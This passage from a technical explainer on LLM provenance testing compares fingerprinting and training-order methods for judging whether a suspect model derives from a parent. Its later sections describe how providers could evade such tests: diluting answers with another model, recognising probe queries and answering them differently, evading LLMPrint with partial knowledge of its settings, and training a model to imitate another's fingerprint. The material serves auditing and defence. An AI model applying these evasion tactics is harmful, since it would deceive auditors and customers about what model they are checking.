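The probability estimates are better with 16 attempts than with 4, but the p-value is slightly worse, so a tester with a fixed budget should probably query more sequences instead of repeating the same ones. This was also an easy case, because the suspect was the parent itself and the sequences came from its most recent pass through the data. Testing a fine-tuned model would probably take more queries.

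For a service that returns probabilities, the paper estimates a cost of $179.20 at the May 2025 prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. This covers 8 million sequences of 8 tokens, or 64 million tokens, which is typically enough for a p-value below 0.001. The tester sends the first token of each sequence and asks for the probability of the second, then sends the first two and asks for the third, and so on. That makes seven requests per sequence:

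- 224 million input tokens at $0.40 per million, or $89.60
- 56 million output tokens at $1.60 per million, or another $89.60

The 56 million requests are a much bigger obstacle than the cost, since they would take six and a half days at 100 per second. The text-only version with one attempt per sequence would cost only about $24 at the same prices but would still need 3 million requests, about a thousand times as many as Nikolić and colleagues used in their main agreement test.

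The tester also has to run the reference model on the same text. Running a model with 6.9 billion parameters on a million 64-token sequences takes about 75 minutes on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip.

### When the tester cannot query the suspect

Sometimes the tester has only text that the suspect may have generated, such as posts from a social media account. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose two tests for this situation.

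The first test relies on models' tendency to repeat phrases from their training data, especially recent data. The tester counts how many short phrases in the suspect's text also appear in each batch of the parent's training data, then checks whether later batches have more matches. This takes a lot of text. For an unmodified Pythia checkpoint, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens and 0.002 with 6.4 million. After another 43,000 steps of training, the median was still 0.29 with 19 million tokens.

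The second test needs much less text but more computation. The tester repeats the end of the parent's training several times from a late checkpoint, shuffling the remaining data each time. If the suspect's text came from the real parent, it should be more likely under the real parent than under these copies. With tiny models trained on children's stories, repeating the last 2% of training gave p-values below 0.001 from 320 tokens of text. But the test lost its power once the suspect was fine-tuned on 1% as many documents as the original training run used.

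The evidence from larger models is weaker than the reported p-values suggest. The OLMo 2 developers had already trained three versions of each model on different shuffles of the last 50 billion tokens, so Kuditipudi and colleagues took text from one version and used the other two for comparison. With 640 tokens, they report median p-values of 0.006 for the 1B model and 0.001 for the 7B model. These values assume that the score follows a standard normal distribution, although its spread is estimated from only two models. Using a t-distribution to account for this gives p-values between 0.12 and 0.15 for both. An exact permutation test with two comparison models cannot give a p-value below 1/3.

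### Why shared training data does not fool the test

Two models trained separately on the same text can agree more than a parent and its own fine-tune, which is the agreement test's most serious weakness. Such models do not cause false positives in the training-order test, because each was trained on its own shuffle of the text. Both will predict a famous speech well and an obscure chemistry paper poorly, but one may have seen the speech early in training and the other late, so the speech's position in one model's training does not help to predict how well the other has memorised it. A model trained separately on the same text is therefore the best *reference* model for the training-order test.

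The same reasoning distinguishes the test from ordinary membership inference, the attempt to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Copyright owners want to know this, but researchers dispute whether the methods can give reliable evidence. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, argue that nobody can calculate the false positive rate for a commercial model. That would require knowing how the model would have behaved without the text, and outsiders can't retrain it to find out.

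They give the example of a model whose developer removed every Harry Potter book from its training data. The model would still assign the books' text a higher probability than a version with the hero renamed Leo Osborne, because its training data included reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. A tester who compared the two versions would wrongly conclude that the model had been trained on the books.

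It is hard to tell whether a model was trained on a particular document, even with unusually good information. Banaei and colleagues compared their model with one trained on the same data in the same order, except for the inserted documents. Even with this comparison, which no real investigator would have, they identified only 3.8% of the documents that appeared once in their model's training data, at a 1% false positive rate. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, looked up exactly how often sentences from six novels appeared in the training data of OLMo 2 and Pythia. Within each book, the number of copies explained less than 1% of the variation in which model family predicted a sentence better.

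A developer can also weaken the evidence by rewording text before training on it. Ertan, Böge and colleagues found in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) that rewording substantially lowered the scores of existing methods, and concluded that membership inference alone is not enough to settle a copyright dispute. A high score also does not prove that the model saw one exact document, because similar documents can produce the same result (*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, 2026).

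These problems arise when the texts being compared differ in more than whether the model saw them. The training-order test compares documents that were all in the parent's training data, in random order, so their position is the only systematic difference between them. Late documents are no more famous than early ones and no more likely to have near-copies elsewhere.

Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend the same kind of randomness for proving that a model trained on a text. A newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to each article, then check how highly the model scores that number compared with all the other possible ones. If the model never saw the number, the number has at most a 1% chance of ranking in the top 1%. The newspaper has to add the numbers before it publishes, whereas most model developers already shuffle their training data for other reasons.

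### Dataset inference

Pooling many documents gives much stronger evidence than testing one. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, 13 inserted documents, each paired with a similar one left out of training, were enough to detect training on them 80% of the time at a 5% significance level. Dataset inference also pools documents, comparing a dataset with a held-out part of it. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) combines 52 membership scores, learns which are informative for the dataset, and tests whether the combined scores differ between the two sets.

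The main difficulty is finding a suitable held-out set. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that authors seldom reserve one and that even a slight mismatch with the text being tested can cause false positives. An author's unpublished drafts, for example, are usually less polished than the published versions. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers that their model had not trained on with posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. In more than 99.9% of trials, the test wrongly indicated that the model had trained on those papers, because it had trained on *other* arXiv papers.

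The original version of dataset inference, designed for classifiers, had a similar problem. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, showed that it could wrongly flag an independent model as stolen when that model was trained on different examples from the same distribution. They also evaded detection by changing how they trained a model on stolen data, which lowered the model's accuracy by about 6 to 13 percentage points.

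*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that dataset inference does not address whether one model descends from another, so even a correct result does not settle a provenance dispute.

### Someone must disclose the order

Unlike the agreement test, the training-order test requires the parent's training data and its order. A developer can run the test privately on its own records, but most developers publish neither the data nor the order, even when they release a model's weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues acknowledge that fear of copyright claims and competition may keep developers from doing so. Outside testers are currently limited mostly to research families such as Pythia and OLMo, unless a regulator can demand the records.

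Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose only part of the order, such as the relative positions of Wikipedia articles. The p-value is still valid as long as the developer shuffled those articles with the rest of the training data, though the smaller sample makes the test less sensitive. Unlike the held-out set in dataset inference, the order does not need to stay secret.

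The training order must be genuine. A dishonest accuser could measure how well the suspect model predicts each document, sort the documents by that score, and present the result as its own training order. The p-value would be tiny, but the proof would not apply because the accuser chose the order after seeing the suspect. A developer can guard against this suspicion by recording a cryptographic hash of the order with a trusted third party before the suspect model exists. The hash is a short code that would change if anyone altered the order.

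## Testing modified models and live services

A tester who has downloaded two models can send both the same text. A live service usually adds to the tester's text before the model receives it, and may filter the reply. The developer has often fine-tuned or compressed the model as well. These changes tend to make a suspect model look less like its parent, and some can also make it look more like unrelated models.

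### Raw and chat-formatted prompts

A pretrained model given "Scholars carefully examined the fragile" might continue with "manuscript". A chat model is designed for conversation, so its software puts the tester's text inside a template, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Some templates also add a system message, a set of standing instructions at the start of the conversation. If the tester doesn't supply one, the template for Qwen2.5's chat models inserts a message that names the model and calls it a helpful assistant. The chat model then replies to what looks like a user's unfinished sentence, so its first word might be "It" or "Could".

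If the parent gets a fragment as raw text and the suspect gets it in chat format, the agreement test compares the first word of a continuation with the first word of a reply. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on their benchmark of 770 pairs. When each model received prompts in its usual format, the agreement test had an AUC of 0.461 for pretrained parents and 0.722 for instruction-tuned ones. When every model received raw text, the AUCs rose to 0.993 and 0.991, with 0.988 across all pairs.

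An AUC of 0.461 is slightly worse than guessing, and the prompt formats may explain it. The seven pretrained parents received raw text, as did the other pretrained models, which count as unrelated. But 48 of the parents' 49 relatives received chat-formatted prompts. Each parent therefore shared a format mostly with unrelated models, and probably agreed with them more for that reason. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged at most 1% of unrelated pairs, the test found one of the 49 relatives, quite possibly the one that received raw text.

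For a downloaded suspect, the remedy is to send raw text to every model. Live chat services seldom allow this, so the tester may have to compare the suspect with the parent's own chat version and put the controls in chat format too. The AUC of 0.722 shows that this only partly solves the problem, since each family has its own template. Before testing the suspect, it's worth trying the chosen format on a known pair, such as the parent and a public fine-tune of it. If the test can't link those two, a low score for the suspect is very weak evidence that it doesn't derive from the parent.

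Multiple-choice questions avoid most of the problem because an answer of "B" means the same thing in any format. Zhang and colleagues' Stemma, which tests for inherited mistakes, had an AUC of 0.967 with the usual formats and 0.965 with raw text. The model still has to name an option, which some models do only if the question is laid out in a certain way. So for each model, Zhang and colleagues try six layouts on 100 separate questions. They discard any layout that makes the model choose the same letter more than 70% of the time, then keep the one that produces the most valid answers. The tester has to choose the layout before comparing the suspect with the parent, because reporting the highest score from several layouts would make false matches more likely.

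### What a live service adds

Zhang and colleagues also ran seven instruction-tuned models under 11 other settings each, without changing the weights. The settings included system messages, role-play (one prompt told the model to imitate Stephen Hawking), instructions to reason step by step, and temperatures up to 1.2. Stemma's AUC was 0.995, compared with 0.570 for the agreement test. The task was easier than the main benchmark in one respect, because 11 of the 12 related suspects for an instruction-tuned parent were the parent itself under another setting. The result therefore mostly shows that Stemma can identify a redeployed model.

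Two of the settings used retrieval, in which the service looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. The documents came from a general reading-comprehension dataset and probably rarely answered the exam questions. A real medical service might retrieve the correct answer to a question, which would hide a mistake the model had inherited. Testers should therefore prefer questions that the service's documents are unlikely to answer.

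However, a service may refuse questions that stray too far from its purpose. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) checked the prompts of existing tests against a filter for off-topic requests, using 18 system messages for assistants such as a museum guide and a shopping adviser. The filter rejected 399 of 450 attempts to send the Wikipedia snippets from Gao and colleagues' equality test. A tester would do better to ask a shopping service questions about shopping that call for judgement rather than a fact it can look up.

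Refusals also distort the score. Suppose a suspect refuses 40 of Stemma's 160 questions and matches the parent on 108 of the other 120. Its match rate is 90% if the tester leaves out the refusals, but 67.5% under Stemma's rule, which counts every invalid answer as a mismatch. Neither figure is clearly right, because a model may refuse the questions on which it would have differed from the parent. The tester should report both, and run the parent and controls under similar instructions to see how many questions they refuse.

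Hidden reasoning causes a similar problem. Some services hide the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, so the first visible word depends on a long text that the tester can't see. A tight output limit, such as the agreement test's one token or Stemma's 16, can also cut the model off before it answers. If the service lets users turn reasoning off, the tester should do so. Otherwise the tester has to allow enough tokens for the model to finish, compare only the final answers, and measure known relatives and controls with reasoning on too. Reasoning may correct inherited mistakes, so a match rate measured without it is not a fair baseline.

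### Prompts that force a choice between two words

Ordinary prompts reveal a model's preferences only by luck. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, instead search for prompts that put the parent in an unusual state, and check whether the suspect responds the same way. Their method, LLMPrint, starts with the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and adds 20 tokens that usually look like gibberish. The tester picks two words of the same kind, such as "cat" and "dog". A search program then keeps swapping tokens in the gibberish to reduce

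−ln σ(*z*₁ − *z*₂) + 0.5 |*z*₁ − *z*₂| + max(0, ln Σₖ exp(*zₖ*) − *z*₁),

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the parent's logits for the two words, the sum covers every other token, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)). The first two terms are smallest when the two words are tied. The third falls to zero once the first word is at least as likely as all the other tokens together. If the search succeeds completely, the parent gives each of the two words a probability of at least a third.

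The same gibberish should have no such effect on an unrelated model. The tester runs 300 of these prompts and counts how often the suspect prefers the same word as the parent. In one comparison, related suspects matched the parent on 60% of prompts on average and unrelated ones on 14%. Hu and colleagues set the cut-off at 1.64 standard deviations above the average of 13 unrelated models. They found a standard deviation of 7.5 points among unrelated suspects, so with an average of 14%, the cut-off would be about 27%.

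The search requires the parent's weights and about 60 hours on one graphics processor. Testing the suspect then takes only 300 queries if the service returns token probabilities, and probabilities for just the 20 most likely tokens work nearly as well as the full list. If the service returns only text, Hu and colleagues send each prompt 100 times, for a total of 30,000 requests. The results are still very noisy because the two words are nearly tied. If a model's true probabilities are 45% and 40%, 100 draws will put the words in the wrong order more than a quarter of the time.

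The tester also needs to decide in advance how to score a suspect that never produces either word. The paper's formula counts this as preferring the first word, which would usually make it a match. Unrelated models would be very unlikely to average as low as 14% under that rule, so such cases were probably scored as mismatches in the experiments.

LLMPrint wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of unrelated suspects in the main text-only experiments. But the 373 fine-tuned models used as unrelated suspects for Llama 3 8B all came from four other base models. If none of those four resembles Llama 3, their descendants probably won't either, so these models give much weaker evidence than 373 independent ones would.

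### Comparing how answers change

Another approach is to alter a prompt slightly and see how the answer changes. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reading Between the Lines* that these changes carry more information about a model's weights than the answers do. They prove an approximate version of this claim, but only for a single artificial neuron, which is far simpler than a language model.

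Their method, ZeroPrint, uses two unfinished pieces of code. The tester makes four variants of each by replacing a few words with similar ones, then sends every version 20 times, which comes to 200 requests. An embedding model turns each prompt and answer into a list of 768 numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. After averaging the answers to each prompt, the tester estimates a matrix *J* such that

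change in answer ≈ *J* × change in prompt.

The score is the correlation between the parent's matrix and the suspect's. Each matrix has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries, and the tester estimates them from only four changes per piece of code. A huge number of matrices would fit about equally well, and the method picks one with small entries. The estimated matrix can't contain much more information than those few changes.

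Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, skip the matrix and compare the changes directly. They introduce typing errors by swapping neighbouring letters in five words of a coding prompt. For each of *K* altered prompts, they subtract the embedding of the original answer from that of the new answer, and scale the difference to length 1. If *rᵢ* is the parent's change for altered prompt *i*, *sᵢ* is the suspect's, and *r̄* and *s̄* are each model's average change, the score is

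(1/*K*) Σᵢ (*rᵢ* − *r̄*) · (*sᵢ* − *s̄*).

Subtracting the averages matters because many models react to any typing error in much the same way, for example by giving a more cautious answer. In this invented example, the embeddings have only two numbers and there are two altered prompts:

| Model | Change 1 | Change 2 | Average similarity to parent | SetPrint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) | | |
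| Suspect A | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.0 | 0.36 |
| Suspect B | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0 |

Suspect B reacts identically to both errors, yet its average similarity to the parent is 0.8. SetPrint removes this shared reaction and gives Suspect B a score of zero. In Han and colleagues' experiments, subtracting the averages raised the AUC from 0.755 to 0.776. Shuffling the suspect's changes so they no longer lined up with the parent's lowered the AUC to 0.494.

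Both methods need to send each prompt several times because random sampling also changes the answers. ZeroPrint's AUC rose from 0.607 with one answer per prompt to 0.720 with 20. It also did better with code than with ordinary questions, perhaps because there are fewer sensible ways to complete a piece of code. However, live services may reject code prompts as off-topic. The off-topic filter in the *AdaptPrint* experiments rejected 62% of ZeroPrint's prompts.

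### Trained classifiers and adaptive questions

*LLMmap* (2024) describes a system that learns to recognise models from their answers to a few targeted questions, eight in the released version. An embedding model converts the questions and answers into numbers, and a trained network condenses these into one fingerprint. The tester then compares this fingerprint with the stored fingerprints of known models.

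LLMmap is designed to identify which model an application is running, and it is less good at finding a modified model's parent. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested it on 22 suspect models. It ranked the right parent first for five of them, with an AUC of about 0.70. Zhang and colleagues got an AUC of 0.67 on their own benchmark, and Shao, Chen and colleagues got 0.63 on another. These results all come from developers of competing methods, but they are fairly consistent. A service's filters can also block LLMmap's questions. In the *AdaptPrint* experiments, a filter for attempts to bypass safety rules rejected four of the eight questions, and a filter for off-topic requests rejected 92% of attempts to send them.

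AdaptPrint avoids fixed questions altogether. A second language model writes a question suited to the service, such as a product comparison for a shopping assistant. The tester then compares the service with each candidate model in three ways:

- **Direct:** the candidate answers the same question.
- **Continuation:** the candidate receives the first part of the service's answer and writes the rest, which the tester compares with what the service wrote.
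- **Follow-up:** the service and the candidate both receive the first question, the service's answer and a new question about it.

The continuation step gives the candidate a long passage in the service's style, which should reduce the influence of a hidden system message. It also needs no extra requests to the service. The similarity score gives equal weight to meaning, measured with embeddings, and to shared word sequences.

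With three starting questions, AdaptPrint picked the right model out of 27 in 80.6% of cases, compared with 48.1% for ZeroPrint and 36.6% for LLMmap. With one question, its accuracy was between 56% and 66%. It did badly on Xiaomi's MiMo, mainly because MiMo's long answers lowered the overlap in word sequences. A measure that ignored the extra length fixed this but lowered overall accuracy to 32.4%.

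Storing fingerprints collected under several system messages also seems to help. ZeroPrint's accuracy rose from 48.1% to 78.2% when Li, Zhang and Meng did this, though they also cut the number of candidates from 27 to 12, which made the task easier. All these figures measure how often a method correctly identifies an existing model. They don't show whether it would match a fine-tuned model to its parent.

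### Five methods on the same models

Zhang and colleagues ran Stemma and four competing methods on their 770 pairs. The first three columns of AUCs are for each model's usual format, and the fourth is for raw text throughout:

| Method | Pretrained parents | Instruction-tuned parents | All parents | All parents, raw text | Requests to suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 0.480 | 0.851 | 0.665 | 0.652 | 8 |
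| LLMPrint | 0.428 | 0.615 | 0.516 | 0.625 | 10,000 |
| Agreement test | 0.461 | 0.722 | 0.556 | 0.988 | 5,000 |
| ZeroPrint | 0.535 | 0.775 | 0.617 | 0.807 | 200 |
| Stemma | 0.964 | 0.970 | 0.967 | 0.965 | 160 |

With pretrained parents and the usual formats, Stemma worked well and the other four methods performed close to chance. But Stemma's developers ran this comparison, and some of their choices disadvantaged the other methods. They used the agreement test without its controls, and only Stemma used a layout chosen for each model. They also gave LLMPrint 100 word pairs and 200 search steps per prompt instead of 300 and 1,000, because the full version would have taken more than 240 days on one graphics processor.

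These cuts may not explain LLMPrint's poor result. When Hu and colleagues cut the search to 200 steps, the method still identified 91% of fine-tuned Llama 3 models. They also report text-only AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' tests, using raw text raised LLMPrint's AUC only to 0.625. It's hard to know which figures to trust until someone else runs the full method on the same models.

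The agreement test failed almost entirely because of the chat format. With raw text, it ranked pairs slightly better than Stemma did. With a single cut-off at a 1% false positive rate, Stemma found 90% of related pairs and the agreement test found 82%, but this gap disappears when pretrained and instruction-tuned parents have separate cut-offs. Either test is therefore a good choice for a suspect model that can be downloaded, but for a live chat service there is better evidence for Stemma, which also needs far fewer requests.

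### Results by type of modification

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, built a benchmark called LeaFBench, which has 149 models and deployments based on seven pretrained models. It covers 13 techniques, some of which change the weights, such as fine-tuning, quantisation and merging, while others leave them alone, such as system messages and retrieval. Later papers report these results:

| Method | What it uses | AUC | True positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
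|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | Internal activations | 0.896 | 63% |
| LLM DNA with a trained classifier | Text | 0.806 | 29% |
| SetPrint | Text | 0.776 | 40% |
| ZeroPrint | Text | 0.720 | 37% |
| Gao and colleagues' equality test | Text | 0.661 | 33% |
| LLMmap | Text | 0.632 | 25% |

The best text-only method found only 40% of related pairs at the strict cut-off, so a negative result from any such method is weak evidence that a model is original. The classifier based on LLM DNA, another kind of response fingerprint, had a higher AUC than SetPrint but found fewer related pairs at that cut-off. These totals pool all 13 techniques, so they can't show whether a method does well on new system messages but badly on merged models.

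Hu and colleagues give separate figures for fine-tuned and quantised models. With text-only access, LLMPrint correctly flagged these shares:

| Parent | Fine-tuned models | Quantised models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94% of 90 | 83% of 24 |
| Mistral 7B | 89% of 103 | 98% of 64 |
| Qwen3 8B | 94% of 48 | 81% of 69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 96% of 102 | 89% of 63 |
| SmolLM2 135M | 87% of 120 | 90% of 10 |

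For three of the five parents, LLMPrint missed a larger share of quantised models than of fine-tuned ones. This is surprising because quantisation usually changes a model's behaviour less than fine-tuning does. One possible reason is that LLMPrint is designed to use near-ties, which small rounding errors can reverse. Stemma instead favours questions on which the parent has a clear preference.

LLMPrint detected 64 of 70 merged models (91%) that included Llama 3 8B. These were popular kinds of merge from Hugging Face, though, and the total doesn't show how detection depends on the share of the weights that came from Llama.

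Hu and colleagues argue that they missed some fine-tuned models because those models had deteriorated. The missed Mistral models scored about 20 points lower than Mistral itself on the MMLU exam questions. But the drop was only 7 points for the Llama models that the text-only test missed, and they report no comparable figure for the models they caught, so deterioration may be only part of the explanation.

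The distilled models in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark count as relatives of the model whose weights they started from, not of their teacher. Success on these models therefore doesn't show that a test can link a student to a teacher whose weights the student never used.

### Symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Many answers name no valid option | The layout doesn't suit the model, or hidden reasoning uses up the token limit | Choose a layout on separate questions; raise the limit; report the score with and without invalid answers |
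| The model keeps choosing the same letter | Letter preference | Rotate the options; discard that layout |
| The service refuses many prompts | A safety or off-topic filter | Ask ordinary questions about the service's subject; run the controls behind similar instructions |
| A known fine-tune of the parent scores as unrelated | The parent and fine-tune received different formats | Use raw text throughout, or the parent's chat version; don't interpret the suspect's score until this works |
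| Controls give very different scores | They received different formats, or one shares training data or ancestry with the suspect | Check the formats and the controls' origins; don't drop the highest-scoring control just because it is inconvenient |
| The score changes with the template | The test is partly measuring the format | Fix the template in advance; repeat the test with others and report the full range for the parent and every control |
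| The score changes between runs | Random sampling, or the provider has changed the model | Send each prompt more often; repeat the first prompts at the end and compare the answers |
| The suspect's answers are much longer than the parent's | A system message or fine-tuning has changed its style | Compare short answers or multiple-choice options instead of whole replies |

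## How altered outputs can defeat a test

A service can hide a model's origin by accident, for example by adding a system message or looking up correct answers. A provider that has copied a model also has a reason to do so on purpose. Security researchers use a threat model to state what such an opponent knows and can change.

Most provenance tests assume a weak adversary. Nikolić and colleagues mainly consider a developer who doesn't know the tester's prompts, controls or settings. They acknowledge that someone could add noise to a model's outputs to hide its parent, but leave defences against this out of scope. Zhang and colleagues assume that the provider knows how Stemma works but not which questions the tester chose, and that nobody has adapted the model or the service to evade it. These assumptions suit a developer who renamed a model and expected nobody to check, but not one who is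 already under investigation.

Researchers who test whether two models are the same consider more hostile providers. Zhu, Ye and colleagues allow for one that chooses which model answers each request based on the prompt and the customer's earlier requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe one that recognises well-known benchmark questions and treats them differently from normal traffic. These providers want their outputs to look like those of the model they advertise. It is easier for a provider in a provenance dispute to make its outputs look unlike the candidate parent's, because there are many more ways to differ from a model than to match it.

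### What each test relies on

| Test | Property of the outputs | Effect of disturbing it |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token agreement | The suspect often starts its answer with the same token as the parent | Randomness and further training lower agreement; if a second model rewrites the answers, the first token comes from that model |
| Shared mistakes | The suspect repeats the parent's unusual wrong answers | Rewording an answer leaves the mistake in place, but further training can correct it |
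| Training order | The suspect predicts text from late in the parent's training slightly better | Randomness averages out over many documents; further training can weaken the trace; rewriting spoils the text-only version, which needs the model's own next token |
| Forced choice between two words | The suspect leans the same way as the parent when two words are nearly tied | A small shift in probabilities can reverse the preference |
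| Reactions to altered prompts | The suspect's answers change in the same direction as the parent's | Randomness adds changes unrelated to the prompt; a rewriting model adds reactions of its own |

If the provider recognises probes and treats them differently from other queries, all of these tests measure the effects of that treatment instead of the model that ordinary customers use.

Randomness is the easiest disturbance to deal with, because the tester can repeat each prompt and keep the most common answer. Suppose a model gives its most likely token a probability of 40% and the next most likely 25%. The first token will appear more often than the second in about 80% of sets of 25 draws and about 97% of sets of 100. But repetition removes only random variation between requests. If the provider has changed the model's token probabilities, repeating the prompt will give a more precise estimate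 of the changed probabilities, not the original ones.

A provider can alter a model's answers after the model has produced them, without changing the model's preferences through further training. Nikolić and colleagues argue that changes extreme enough to hide a parent would cost almost as much as training from scratch, but that may be true only of further training.

### The arithmetic of dilution

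Suppose a provider answers a random half of all requests with an unrelated model. In the earlier example of the agreement test, the suspect agreed with the candidate parent on 45% of 1,000 prompts and with the nearest control on 38%. If the unrelated model agrees with each of them on 30% of prompts, the mixed service will agree with the parent on 37.5% and with the control on 34%. The gap shrinks from 7 points to 3.5, and

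z = (0.375 − 0.34) / √(2 × 0.3575 × 0.6425 / 1,000) ≈ 1.6.

The p-value rises from 0.0007 to 0.051, so the test narrowly fails to flag the suspect. Chance variation falls with the square root of the number of prompts, so the tester needs about four times as many prompts to offset the halving of the gap. With 4,000 prompts, z rises to 3.3.

More generally, if another model answers a share *s* of the requests, the gap shrinks to (1 − *s*) of its original size, and the tester needs about 1/(1 − *s*)² times as many prompts:

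| Share answered by another model | Gap | Prompts needed to match 1,000 undiluted ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 points | 1,000 |
| 10% | 6.3 points | 1,200 |
| 25% | 5.3 points | 1,800 |
| 50% | 3.5 points | 4,000 |
| 75% | 1.8 points | 16,000 |
| 90% | 0.7 points | 100,000 |

A tester can therefore overcome moderate dilution by sending more queries. Extreme dilution is much harder to overcome, but a provider that answers 90% of requests with another model gets little use from the one it copied.

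The table assumes that the other model resembles the parent and the control equally. If it resembles the control more, the gap shrinks faster and may reverse, and extra prompts can't correct that.

Dilution can do more damage to a test with a fixed set of questions. In the earlier example of 40 questions, relatives match the parent's mistakes 90% of the time and unrelated models 30%. A service that answers half its requests with a relative and half with an unrelated model would match about 60% of the time, or on 24 questions. The likelihood ratio is then 3²⁴/7¹⁶ ≈ 0.0085, so the result looks about 120 times as likely from an unrelated model as from a relative.

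Neither explanation fits, though. If the questions are independent, an unrelated model would match on 24 or more only about once in 12,000 tests. The tester can add a third explanation, that a relative answers half the requests. Compared with an unrelated model, its likelihood ratio is

(0.6/0.3)²⁴ × (0.4/0.7)¹⁶ ≈ 2,200.

The same 24 matches now favour derivation, though similar training data could also explain them. A score halfway between those of related and unrelated models is therefore a reason to investigate further rather than to rule out derivation.

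### How much the evader knows

Hu and colleagues measured how well LLMPrint, their forced-choice test, withstands deliberate evasion. They started with models derived from Llama 3 8B that the test had correctly flagged, and tried to make them pass as unrelated under three assumptions about what the evader knew:

| What the evader knew | Share of the models still detected |
|---|---|
| The exact prompts and word pairs | 0% |
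| The method, its settings and its opening instruction, but not the word pairs | 16.7% |
| Only the general idea of the method | 96.7% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that LLMPrint is strongly robust to evasion, but the middle row doesn't support this. There, the evader had never seen the tester's prompts and still got five out of six models past the test. Hu and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an evader to know the opening instruction, yet they published it in their paper, along with the default settings and the 400 words from which they draw the pairs. Anyone who runs LLMPrint as published should therefore expect results closer to the middle row than the bottom one. A tester can make evasion less likely to succeed by also changing the instruction, the settings and the word list, and keeping the new ones private.

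Other kinds of fingerprint have proved no harder to evade. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) evaded 94% to 100% of the checks in nine of ten other schemes and 65% in the tenth, while keeping the models useful.

### Why a clean result is weak evidence

Altering a model's outputs nearly always makes them less like the parent's, so evasion mainly produces false negatives. The possibility of evasion is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt a negative result than a positive one.

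Suppose an investigator thinks there is an even chance that a suspect derives from a particular parent. The test catches 90% of derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. The table shows the probability of derivation after each result, and what happens if evasion cuts the detection rate to 17%, about the figure in the middle row above:

| | After a clean result | After a positive result |
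|---|---|---|
| No evasion | 9% | 99% |
| Evasion cuts detection to 17% | 46% | 94% |

A negative result makes derivation unlikely if developers of derived models don't alter outputs to evade the test. If they do, the result lowers the probability of derivation only from 50% to 46%, so the investigator learns almost nothing. A positive result is strong evidence of derivation in both cases, because innocent developers have no reason to make their models resemble someone else's.

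A negative result is stronger evidence when the provider had less control over the test. If the tester ran downloaded weights on their own machine, the provider couldn't have rerouted requests or rewritten answers, though it could have trained the model beforehand to evade the test. If the provider refused to share anything and knew a test was coming, a negative result hardly counts in its favour. Even with an honest provider, a negative result may only mean that the tester used too few prompts, as Nikolić and colleagues point out.

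Evading a test may also make a model worse, as happened to the models that escaped the training-order test. But a tester can't rely on this, because a provider that recognises the test's probes can alter only its answers to those, without making the service worse for anyone else.

### When one model imitates another

Altered outputs can also produce a false match. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) showed in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* that a provider can cheaply train a weak model to pass fingerprint checks as a stronger one.

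A dishonest accuser could train its own model to imitate a competitor's, then falsely present it as the parent. An agreement test would flag the two models as related but wouldn't show which came first. The tester should therefore require a copy of the alleged parent that someone independent of the accuser held before the suspect's release. A match across several unrelated kinds of prompt is also harder to fake, because imitation is easiest on prompts the imitator expects.

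### Private and ordinary-looking probes

Stemma's questions come from a public set, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could change how a model answers such questions. They suggest combining several datasets or writing private questions.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) provides some evidence that private probes help. An evader who knew the whole method trained models to hide their parentage on one set of probes, but the method still worked on the owner's 200 private ones. However, that method examines a model's internal computations, so the result may not carry over to tests of outputs. Private probes also don't protect a test if the evader can guess what they are like. In the LLMPrint experiment, keeping the word pairs private wasn't enough because the evader could make similar probes with the same method.

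A probe also stops being private once the tester sends it, because the provider can log it. A tester who expects to repeat the test should hold back a second set of probes. Secrecy also raises a fairness problem, because the accused developer may suspect that the tester picked whichever questions gave the highest score. The tester would address that suspicion by recording a cryptographic hash of the full list before the test and publishing the list afterwards.

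Probes should also look like normal traffic, or a provider can recognise them without knowing the list. Zhu, Ye and colleagues' rank test uses ordinary user prompts, which meet this requirement, but LLMPrint's gibberish is much easier to spot. Hu and colleagues tried a filter for improbable text, set loosely enough to accept 99.9% of ordinary exam questions, and it blocked 19% of their prompts. The remaining prompts still identified 92% of the fine-tuned Llama models. Even if an unrelated model had answered the blocked prompts, the typical match rate for a relative would have fallen only from 60% to about 51%, well above the cut-off of about 27%. But a provider could build a filter specifically for these prompts, which might catch many more.

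Li, Zhang and Meng's AdaptPrint writes new questions for each service, so in principle the provider has no fixed list to recognise.

A tester can also check directly whether the provider treats well-known probes differently, by sending both well-known probes and disguised ones that measure the same thing. If the suspect matches the parent much more often on the disguised probes, while known relatives and controls show no such difference, the provider may be recognising the well-known ones. These checks do not help if the provider alters every answer.

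### Checking the service against an inspected copy

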